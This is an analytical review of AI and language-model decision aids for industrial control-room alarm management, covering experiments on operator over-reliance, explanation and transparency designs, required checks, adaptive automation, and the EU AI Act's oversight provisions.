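Language models can raise alarms too. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a language-model agent, which uses the model to judge the condition of industrial machines in several steps. In 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, it raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm. The researchers call this 5% false-alarm rate much better than that of existing systems, but they warn that running the agent longer on healthy machines would produce more false alarms. With only 20 tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%.

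Summaries go further and replace the alarm list with a few sentences. *AlertGuardian* (2026) tested this approach in cloud computing, where engineers face floods of alerts about servers. A filter first removes irrelevant alerts, but more than a dozen critical ones can remain. A language model then looks up the company's documents and past incidents and writes a summary with the likely fault, its location and a remedy. The system uses a general model instead of a reasoning model because it answers faster, and a control room would face the same choice.

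A language model's summary can hide an alarm more thoroughly than a suppression rule can. Engineers can check in advance which alarms a rule will hide, but not which ones a model will leave out. A summary that covers 11 of 12 alarms reads as smoothly as a complete one, so operators may not notice that one is missing.

The benefit to operators is often assumed. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for a small reactor testbed. Its evaluation checked, for example, that the assistant quoted the outlet temperature correctly and gave specific instructions. The paper concludes that the assistant reduces cognitive load. The assistant must give correct numbers to do that, but checking them does not measure operators' workload, and operators still have to read the text.

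Some researchers bypass the operator altogether. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) had language models respond to alarms in a simulated chemical plant. The models could adjust set-points and start prepared procedures, and software checked each action before it took effect. In 39 test runs, the plant tripped 15 times under ordinary automatic control, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5, set to reason at length, kept it within limits every time.

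A simple table of rules also prevented all 15 trips, but it identified the cause in only two of them, while Sonnet-5 identified it in all 15. A system can evidently keep the plant running without being able to explain the fault, and an operator who reads a diagnosis depends on that explanation. Sonnet-5's diagnosis was right in 85% of all 39 runs, but Alhazmi counted a run as correct if the model gave the right diagnosis at any point. An operator who saw several diagnoses in a row would not know which to believe.

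In one run, Sonnet-5 with less reasoning attributed a change in the feed's composition to a sticking valve. The software approved all its actions, and the plant tripped. This was a single case, but it shows that a wrong diagnosis can lead to a series of acceptable actions.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, ran a similar test with 20 fault scenarios in a simulated reactor and distillation tower. Without intervention, 18 ended in a plant stop. With some form of check on their actions, three of the four language models reduced that number to between five and eight. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single action the researchers evaluated would have prevented a stop, so five stops may be close to the best possible result.

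The smallest model had 13 stops with no check, seven with fixed rules as the check and 15 with a language model as judge. A plant that uses one language model to filter or summarise alarms therefore cannot assume that a second one will catch its mistakes.

These agents acted by themselves, so their results do not show what operators would do with the same diagnoses. The closest human evidence is still the test of prioritised alarms on the formaldehyde plant, but the lower-priority alarms stayed on the list, so it did not test what people do when a filter hides an alarm they need.

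### Products and projects now in use

Honeywell released its Experion Operations Assistant in April 2026. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that it uses language models and a site's own data to warn operators of coming problems. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. Honeywell (2025) had earlier announced an average warning of 12 minutes for five forecast events at a TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas.

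These appear to be the vendor's own figures, and neither account gives a false-alarm rate or the number of alarms that came without a forecast. How useful five correct forecasts are depends on whether the assistant also made five wrong ones or 500. False forecasts may also have been hard to count in the pilots, because no alarm follows either a false forecast or a correct one that the operator acts on in time. A plant could count them by first running the assistant with its forecasts hidden from operators and checking which ones come true.

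Other companies sell groups of agents for troubleshooting. *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a September 2026 press release on Chemical Online, describes a system with four agents. One detects unusual patterns before conventional alarms sound, one suggests solutions, one records operators' observations, and one drafts the handover to the next shift. ControlRooms says the system is live at more than 30 plants and that the first agent filters out false positives, but it gives no false-positive rate. The handover agent also filters information, because the next crew may never hear about a problem that its summary leaves out.

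In November 2026, UptimeAI (2026) announced a three-year contract with Chevron for agents that diagnose equipment problems, but it published no performance figures. The company says it aims to cut the time for decisions from days or weeks to hours, which is still too slow for an alarm flood. The platform Honeywell plans to install at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria is likewise meant largely for engineers who investigate problems and look for production gains (Chemical Processing, *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*).

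The British water industry is working on overload more directly. *Reducing alarm overload in water networks with AI and machine learning*, by Softwire, the developer of a tool called Smart Alarm Management, reports that each control room operator at Northumbrian Water handles about 45 alarms an hour, with peaks of 200. It gives the recommended limit as 30 an hour, but EEMUA considers even that rate, five in 10 minutes, probably too demanding for steady running.

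The tool groups alarms that seem to have the same cause, so 20 alarms can appear as one item with a priority and a recommended action. Softwire says a proof of concept on real data reduced alarm volume by 75%. If the reduction applied evenly, 45 alarms an hour would become about 11. But Softwire does not say how often the tool put an alarm in the wrong group. If the tool groups an alarm for a burst main with 19 alarms from a power cut, an operator who reads only the heading will miss it.

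Northumbrian Water says the project has £1.6 million from the regulator's innovation fund. The tool is still under development. Water Online's *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* reported in November 2026 that the team had finished its technical designs. A second group is writing guidelines for managing alarms, based on oil and gas industry standards. Those guidelines could help even if the AI works less well than hoped, since much of what plants have achieved so far has come from the basic methods.

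US nuclear plants mostly use AI to search and write documents. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese news summary, says IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. One tool, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, answers questions from technical records and finds reports of similar events at other plants. Atomic Canyon (2026) developed it with industry bodies. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, told IEEE Spectrum that people would remain involved in running plants for a very long time and that nobody wants a machine to make decisions that could affect operations.

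AI tools for nuclear plants are already starting to extend from documents to operations. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the assistant will also get a troubleshooting tool, which Atomic Canyon planned to pilot before the end of 2026. Another company, Nuclearn (2026), says that several nuclear plants already use its software to diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms. The software is mainly for engineers, and the company claims it speeds up diagnosis but gives no figures or false-alarm rate. In a later announcement, Nuclearn (2026) said it would use data from training simulators to develop decision support for operators.

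Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory are also developing AI for the control room. They have paired a diagnostic program with generative AI that explains faults to operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. None of these tools controls a reactor. However, 404 Media quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticising the US Department of Energy's aspiration to reduce human intervention in normal operation to less than 5%.

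## Whether explanations and required checks help operators catch wrong advice

Explanations like those from Argonne's diagnostic program could help operators judge a diagnosis before they accept it. Other designs require operators to take a step first, such as recording their own diagnosis. Both approaches take attention, and an operator in an alarm flood has little to spare.

### Showing what the automation is doing

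Transparency means showing the operator what the automation is doing, why, and how certain it is. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what can happen without it. The automatic system behind its two accidents worked silently, and the flight manual did not mention it, so the pilots could not tell what they were fighting. But Skraaning and colleagues warn that extreme transparency would almost certainly overload operators.

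Skraaning and Jamieson tested automation transparency on licensed operators in three nuclear simulator experiments, published in 2021 as *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir summarise all three in their 2022 review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. In the first two, operators ran the plant with the help of many separate automatic devices. The transparent version showed each device's activity next to the equipment it controlled, provided more detail on extra displays, and reported in words what the automation was doing.

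The third appears to be the 2009 experiment in which automation started up the whole plant. The transparent version of the automation had two separate displays that listed the current step, any alerts, and past and present actions.

| Effect of more transparency | Separate devices (first two experiments) | Whole-plant automation (third experiment) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
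| Noticing abnormal readings | Better | Worse |
| Completing the task | Better | No difference |
| Perceived workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Higher in the second experiment only | No difference |

The placement of the information may explain much of the difference. An operator who looks at a valve and sees beside it that a controller is closing it learns about both at a glance. With a separate display, the operator has to divide attention between the display and the plant. In the third experiment, operators with the extra displays also checked system information less often, and Skraaning and colleagues cite this experiment as a case of transparency distracting operators from their main tasks. But the two kinds of automation differed in many other ways, so placement is only one possible cause.

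In the second experiment, awareness scores on the SART questionnaire improved when the system reported both what equipment had failed and why. That fits the idea that reasons help more than a list of actions, but van de Merwe and colleagues suspect the questionnaire may measure confidence more than awareness.

These are among the few transparency results from real plant operators. Of the 17 experiments in the review, 12 used people who were not experts in the task, and the nuclear study was the only one from a process plant. Workload rose with transparency in only two of the 17, so the extra information doesn't usually seem to add to workload, at least in a laboratory. But the nuclear experiments, as the review describes them, measured how operators dealt with upsets and interruptions, not whether they would reject a confident recommendation to do the wrong thing.

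### Explained advice that is sometimes wrong

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, did test that, with 193 students and members of the public. In each of 120 missions, participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone and a boat, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Hazards along the route, such as thunderstorms, changed these figures. An aid called the Recommender did the calculation and proposed one vehicle. It was 65% reliable for half the participants and 90% reliable for the others.

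All participants saw the Recommender's final scores as bars on a graph. Half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If a storm added 14 minutes to a journey but the Recommender added only 10, these participants could find the error by comparing the 14 on the map with the 10 on the graph. The others had to work out the correct score themselves.

| Measure | Less explanation | Fuller explanation |
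| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted a right plan and correctly judged the aid's information | 88% | 94% |
| Rejected a wrong plan from the 90% reliable aid | 67% | 65% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload on NASA-TLX, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

The fuller explanation saved time, lowered workload and helped people use good advice. It helped most with the less reliable aid, where people without the fuller explanation did worst at accepting right plans and judging the information behind them. But it did not help people catch wrong advice from the more reliable aid, and they accepted about a third of the wrong plans with or without it.

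This result is discouraging because the experiment gave people unusually good conditions for catching errors. They had to state on every mission whether the Recommender's information was accurate, which amounts to a required check. After each one, they also learned whether the aid and their own decision had been right.

People given the fuller explanation rejected 76% of wrong plans when the aid was 65% reliable, but only 65% when it was 90% reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the explanation less closely when the aid had a good record. They cannot tell whether people failed to look at the explanation or looked without understanding it, a distinction that also mattered in the AutoCAMS experiments. The drop itself is uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.02 appears to come from a one-sided test and the overall analysis showed no significant difference in the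 effect of reliability between the levels of explanation. The rejection rate for the more reliable aid is also based on at most 12 wrong plans per person.

A related experiment, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), reports that transparency made people check the automation less and decide faster, and counts this as a benefit. Checking less is a benefit only if the explanation replaces the check, as it does when a person can see the error in the explanation. If people check less simply because an explanation is there, they may be more likely to accept wrong advice. In the same experiment, people checked more on high-risk missions. Their workload rose, but they also rejected more of the wrong advice, so people evidently can put in more effort when a mistake would be serious.

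Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people doing a similar vehicle task were no more accurate when they could choose how much explanation to see than when the level was fixed. People who do not suspect an error have little reason to ask for the details that would reveal it. The first experiment had 73 undergraduates, each of whom completed 150 missions.

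### Explanations that persuade

An explanation helps most when it points to something the operator can check against an independent source. Suppose an aid displays a diagnosis that liquid is reaching the fuel gas drum from a tower in the gas plant. If the explanation is that the tower's level gauge reads 95% and the valve feeding it is open, the operator can check both in a few seconds. If the explanation is only that the pattern is typical of an overflowing tower, the operator learns more about the basis for the diagnosis but has nothing new to check. The second explanation may still make the diagnosis seem better founded.

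Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people decide whether to use an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. Their participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money they could earn for a right answer. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if reading it takes much less effort than doing the task. Few plant diagnoses are as easy to verify as a route through a maze, which anyone can trace to see whether it hits a wall.

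An explanation can also misstate how the aid reached its output. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish models that people can interpret directly from opaque models, which need a separate method to explain their output afterwards. The influence diagram for the formaldehyde plant is close to directly interpretable, because an engineer can inspect its links and probabilities. A language model is opaque. It can write out its reasoning step by step, but Conklin and colleagues cite research showing that such text often does not match the computation that produced the answer. An operator may therefore find every step reasonable and still not know why the model reached its conclusion.

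Fluent text creates a further problem because people use it to judge accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people overestimated how likely a model's answers were to be right when the answers came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better.

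Those participants were judging answers to test questions, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown. But the finding gives designers a reason to keep an assistant's answers short and have it say when it is unsure. It also suggests that an assistant should sound less certain when guessing about an unfamiliar upset than when answering a routine question about last night's levels.

A number can express doubt more precisely than words can. If an aid gives 100 diagnoses a confidence of 90% each, about 90 of them should be right. Engineers can check this against past faults, but the figure may be unreliable for a new fault because the aid has had nothing comparable to learn from. A high figure would then mislead the operator. Like likelihood alerts, the figure also gives no information about what else might be wrong.

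Evidence is mixed on whether showing an AI agent's uncertainty helps the people who use it. Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, describes a study in which showing an agent's reasoning and predictions improved awareness, but not when the display also showed uncertainty. In another study it reviewed, people's trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. Van de Merwe and colleagues report a study of a helicopter working with uncrewed aircraft, in which a display combining reasoning, predictions and uncertainty improved awareness. All these studies used military tasks, and none of them settles how an aid should present its confidence to a board operator.

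The assistant could instead collect evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues that followed security analysts as they worked with a language model in a live operations centre. The analysts used the model to understand events and build context, but did not rely on it for final decisions. Singh and colleagues advised showing evidence instead of recommendations. For the fuel gas drum, an assistant could list every flow into the drum and mark those above normal. The operator would still have to find the source, so this saves less work than a diagnosis would.

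### Making the operator think first

Operators can skip an explanation, but a required check, which researchers also call a cognitive forcing function, changes the order of work so that they cannot simply accept the advice. The usual reference is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who took the idea from medicine and tested it on AI advice.

In one online study, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace so that the meal would contain fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, with or without extra information. Others had to make their own choice before seeing it, wait for it to appear, or click to request it.

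These three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explained advice immediately. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In a plant, operators who dislike a required step will look for a quick way through it, and the step may be least helpful to those who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who need it most.

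In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-ray images with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first seems to have made them more attached to their own answer without making them better at spotting a wrong answer. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

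Suppose an aid gives 1,000 diagnoses, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Without a required check, operators accept 98% of the right diagnoses and 60% of the wrong ones. If the check lowers those rates to 95% and 40%, operators accept 10 fewer wrong diagnoses but reject about 29 more right ones. Even ignoring the time it takes, the check is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong diagnosis does at least about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In a plant it could easily do more than that, but the ratio will differ from one decision to another.

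Judging before seeing the AI's advice is also more practical for quick tasks. In the luggage experiments, getting the advice after inspecting the image protected hurried screeners, but a bag takes only seconds to inspect. An operator may need ten minutes to diagnose an unfamiliar upset without the AI's advice, which removes most of the reason for having the aid.

Delaying the advice is simpler, since the operator only has to wait. But they may not spend that time thinking about the problem, and in a control room another alarm will probably interrupt them. A delay could also waste the early warning that made the AI on the formaldehyde plant useful.

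Asking for a reason may fit control room work better, because it can direct attention to a particular reading, but it would have to require more than a click. Skitka's students ignored instructions to verify the aid, and many AutoCAMS students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading without taking it in. If the system had asked them to enter the nitrogen flow and say whether it was normal, some of those who later misremembered it might have noticed that it conflicted with the diagnosis. This is a guess based on how the errors arose, and a busy operator could still type anything to dismiss the prompt. A free-text box would probably be worse, since people can copy the aid's explanation into it.

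### What a check costs in a flood

A check pays when the chance that it catches wrong advice, multiplied by the loss avoided, exceeds the cost of the time it takes. On a quiet shift, that cost is little more than the operator's wages. During an alarm flood, it also includes the harm from delaying other work. Suppose 30 alarms arrive every 10 minutes, so six arrive during a two-minute check. If one alarm in 20 needs prompt action, and leaving such an alarm until after the check costs $10,000 on average, the two minutes cost about $3,000. The table assumes that acting on wrong advice costs $200,000 and that a check catches half the errors.

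| Situation | Chance the advice is wrong | Value of the check | Cost of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet shift, two-minute check | 1% | $1,000 | $3 |
| Flood, two-minute check | 1% | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Flood, 20-second check | 1% | $1,000 | $500 |
| Flood with an unfamiliar fault, two-minute check | 5% | $5,000 | $3,000 |

These figures are invented, but the comparison holds more generally. Requiring a check can make sense on a quiet shift but do harm during an alarm flood, unless a good explanation shortens the check. In the third row, for example, the operator only has to look at the one gauge the aid named.

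The last row complicates any rule that drops checks when operators are busy. During severe upsets, an aid is most likely to face conditions unlike those it was trained on, and a wrong action may do the most harm. A check can therefore become more useful as it becomes harder to fit in, and the operator may not know whether it is worth the time. The AI on the formaldehyde plant already calculated whether the readings fitted together, so a plant could partly address this by requiring a check only when they did not. Nobody seems to have tried this with operators.

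The burden of checking also depends on who does it. A second board operator or an engineer could examine the diagnosis while the first operator handles alarms. But in Skitka's study, pairs made about as many errors as individuals, so the second person would probably need to be assigned the check as a separate task rather than share it.

### Support that changes with conditions

If the need for help and the effort of checking both change during a shift, a fixed design will sometimes be wrong. Adaptive automation moves work between the person and the system as conditions change. The NRC has examined its possible use in nuclear plants, including which conditions should trigger a change.

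The trigger is difficult to design. According to Conklin and colleagues, earlier systems relied on brain activity, heart rate or a count of the person's errors. Researchers using several sensors, including eye trackers, have identified high load in the laboratory with more than 90% accuracy. But operators would have to wear some of this equipment for a whole shift, and the measurement can fail if a sensor slips. Counting errors requires no sensors but reveals overload only after it has affected the work. The formaldehyde project's proposal to predict from control system logs who will fail would not require the equipment, but it has its own timing problem.

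Conklin and colleagues propose to estimate load from the surroundings instead. For example, the system on their submarine would assume high load if more than 15 other vessels were nearby or the crew had made three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. A refinery could use the alarm rate and the number of controllers in manual mode. When load was low, the sailor would review many of the AI's decisions in full, which would also keep their skills up. As load rose, the system would handle more cases itself and show the sailor only the most doubtful step in the riskiest ones. If communications allowed, it could send a difficult case to specialists on shore.

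This follows the logic of the cost rule, but it gives the AI most freedom when people are least able to supervise it. Conklin and colleagues recognise that their system could teach operators to approve everything, so they would log every case the AI handled alone and regularly make the operator review a sample. They also treat workload and danger separately, so that a high threat makes the system more likely to involve the sailor, even on a busy watch. They say their main assumption, that such data can predict how well people review the AI's work, still has to be tested. They name industrial control as another possible use.

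The reverse approach, giving work back to the person, has some experimental support. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) temporarily returned an automated monitoring task to people in a flight simulation. The participants were better at noticing failures after the automation took over again. This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the plant by hand for part of every shift. However, the participants were not plant operators. Such a handover also belongs in a quiet period, since handing work back during an alarm flood would add to the overload.

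When tasks shift between the operator and the aid, the operator also has to keep track of who is doing what. If an aid recommends closing a valve during normal operation but closes it automatically during an alarm flood, an operator may assume that it is still waiting for approval, or that it has acted when it has not. If high workload triggered the switch, it would happen when the operator was least likely to notice a message about it.

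### Dividing the work by the time available

Operators of the Dutch electricity grid at TenneT have an AI tool, GridOptions, that identifies lines that may become overloaded up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to reroute the power. It shows evidence for and against several options instead of picking one. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, write that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they report no measurements of either.

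They propose letting operators steer the tool's calculations and dividing the work differently depending on how much time is left. They based the designs on two sessions in TenneT's control room, in which operators explained their thinking aloud.

| Time available | What the operator does | What the AI does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes | Limits the problem, then chooses and carries out a plan | Searches quickly within those limits | One plan |
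| Hours | Sets priorities and refines the options | Recalculates after each change | Several plans for use as conditions change |
| A day | Compares forecasts and looks for patterns | Calculates plans for different forecasts | Groups of plans for different situations |

In the most urgent case, a line fails unexpectedly. The operator first looks at plans the system already calculated for the loss of a single part of the grid. They then ask the AI to check, with the latest data, whether the grid could also survive a second loss. To get an answer in time, they limit the search to one region and less than five minutes. The AI returns options with their advantages and drawbacks, and the operator chooses.

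With a day to spare, the operator can question the plans much more thoroughly. If two weather forecasts point to different overloads, the operator can ask the AI for a plan for each and have it test each plan against the other forecast. A plan that works under both is safer to adopt. The operator can also wait, because the forecasts will improve.

The designs come close to having operators judge first, since an operator has to form a view of the problem before telling the AI where to search. This could also be a weakness, because if the operator limits the search to the wrong region, the AI may return an answer that is good within that region but doesn't address the actual problem. Similarly, the supervisor of crew 4 at Halden kept the crew looking at one steam generator.

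The larger advantage is that operators do much of the checking early, when they have time for it. An operator who examined a plan yesterday afternoon has better grounds for adopting it quickly tonight than one who first sees it during an emergency. Refineries cannot forecast most upsets a day ahead, but their crews could examine an aid's standard responses in advance, such as what it would recommend if the fuel gas drum began to fill. During an upset, they would then need to check only whether the situation matched the one they had examined.

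So far this is only a design, and Koster and colleagues plan usability tests for a later stage, after the prototype. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), the thesis behind the work, includes expert feedback on the design. Experts can judge whether the steps fit the job, but their feedback can't show how often operators would notice a bad plan with five minutes left.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a trial in a replica of a grid control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The participants had substantial experience of control room procedures and used a machine-learning tool that recommended which possible failures to examine. Because of COVID restrictions, they worked alone instead of as a crew. Researchers could use the same room to test whether a required check helps operators catch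 wrong advice, by planting wrong recommendations and varying the time available, with and without the check.

### Automation bias in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the article's term for the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. The article emphasizes systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as most of the aids discussed here do.

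Whether it applies to a particular plant is less obvious. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which covers some systems at grids, power stations and waterworks. The list does not name refineries or chemical plants, but AI there can still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as some pressure equipment, that needs outside certification under other EU laws.

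Much depends on what counts as a safety component. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines these as components that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI that shuts a valve to prevent an explosion would presumably qualify, while one that looks for ways to save fuel probably would not. An assistant that tells an operator which tower is overflowing is harder to classify. Its supplier could say that the operator makes the decision, but a wrong answer could still contribute to an accident.

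Plants are already choosing and installing assistants, but these oversight duties do not apply yet. An amending law moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in certified products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Knowing about the bias also helps only modestly. Teaching Skitka's students about automation errors reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors, and many AutoCAMS students followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had been warned to check every diagnosis. Seeing the aid fail once in training seemed to help more.

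A supplier could use such failures in training, place the relevant readings beside each recommendation and test whether operators reject planted errors. Article 14 allows all of this, since it requires effective oversight and measures proportionate to the risk. But it does not specify what share of wrong recommendations an operator should be able to catch, or how busy the operator should be during the test.
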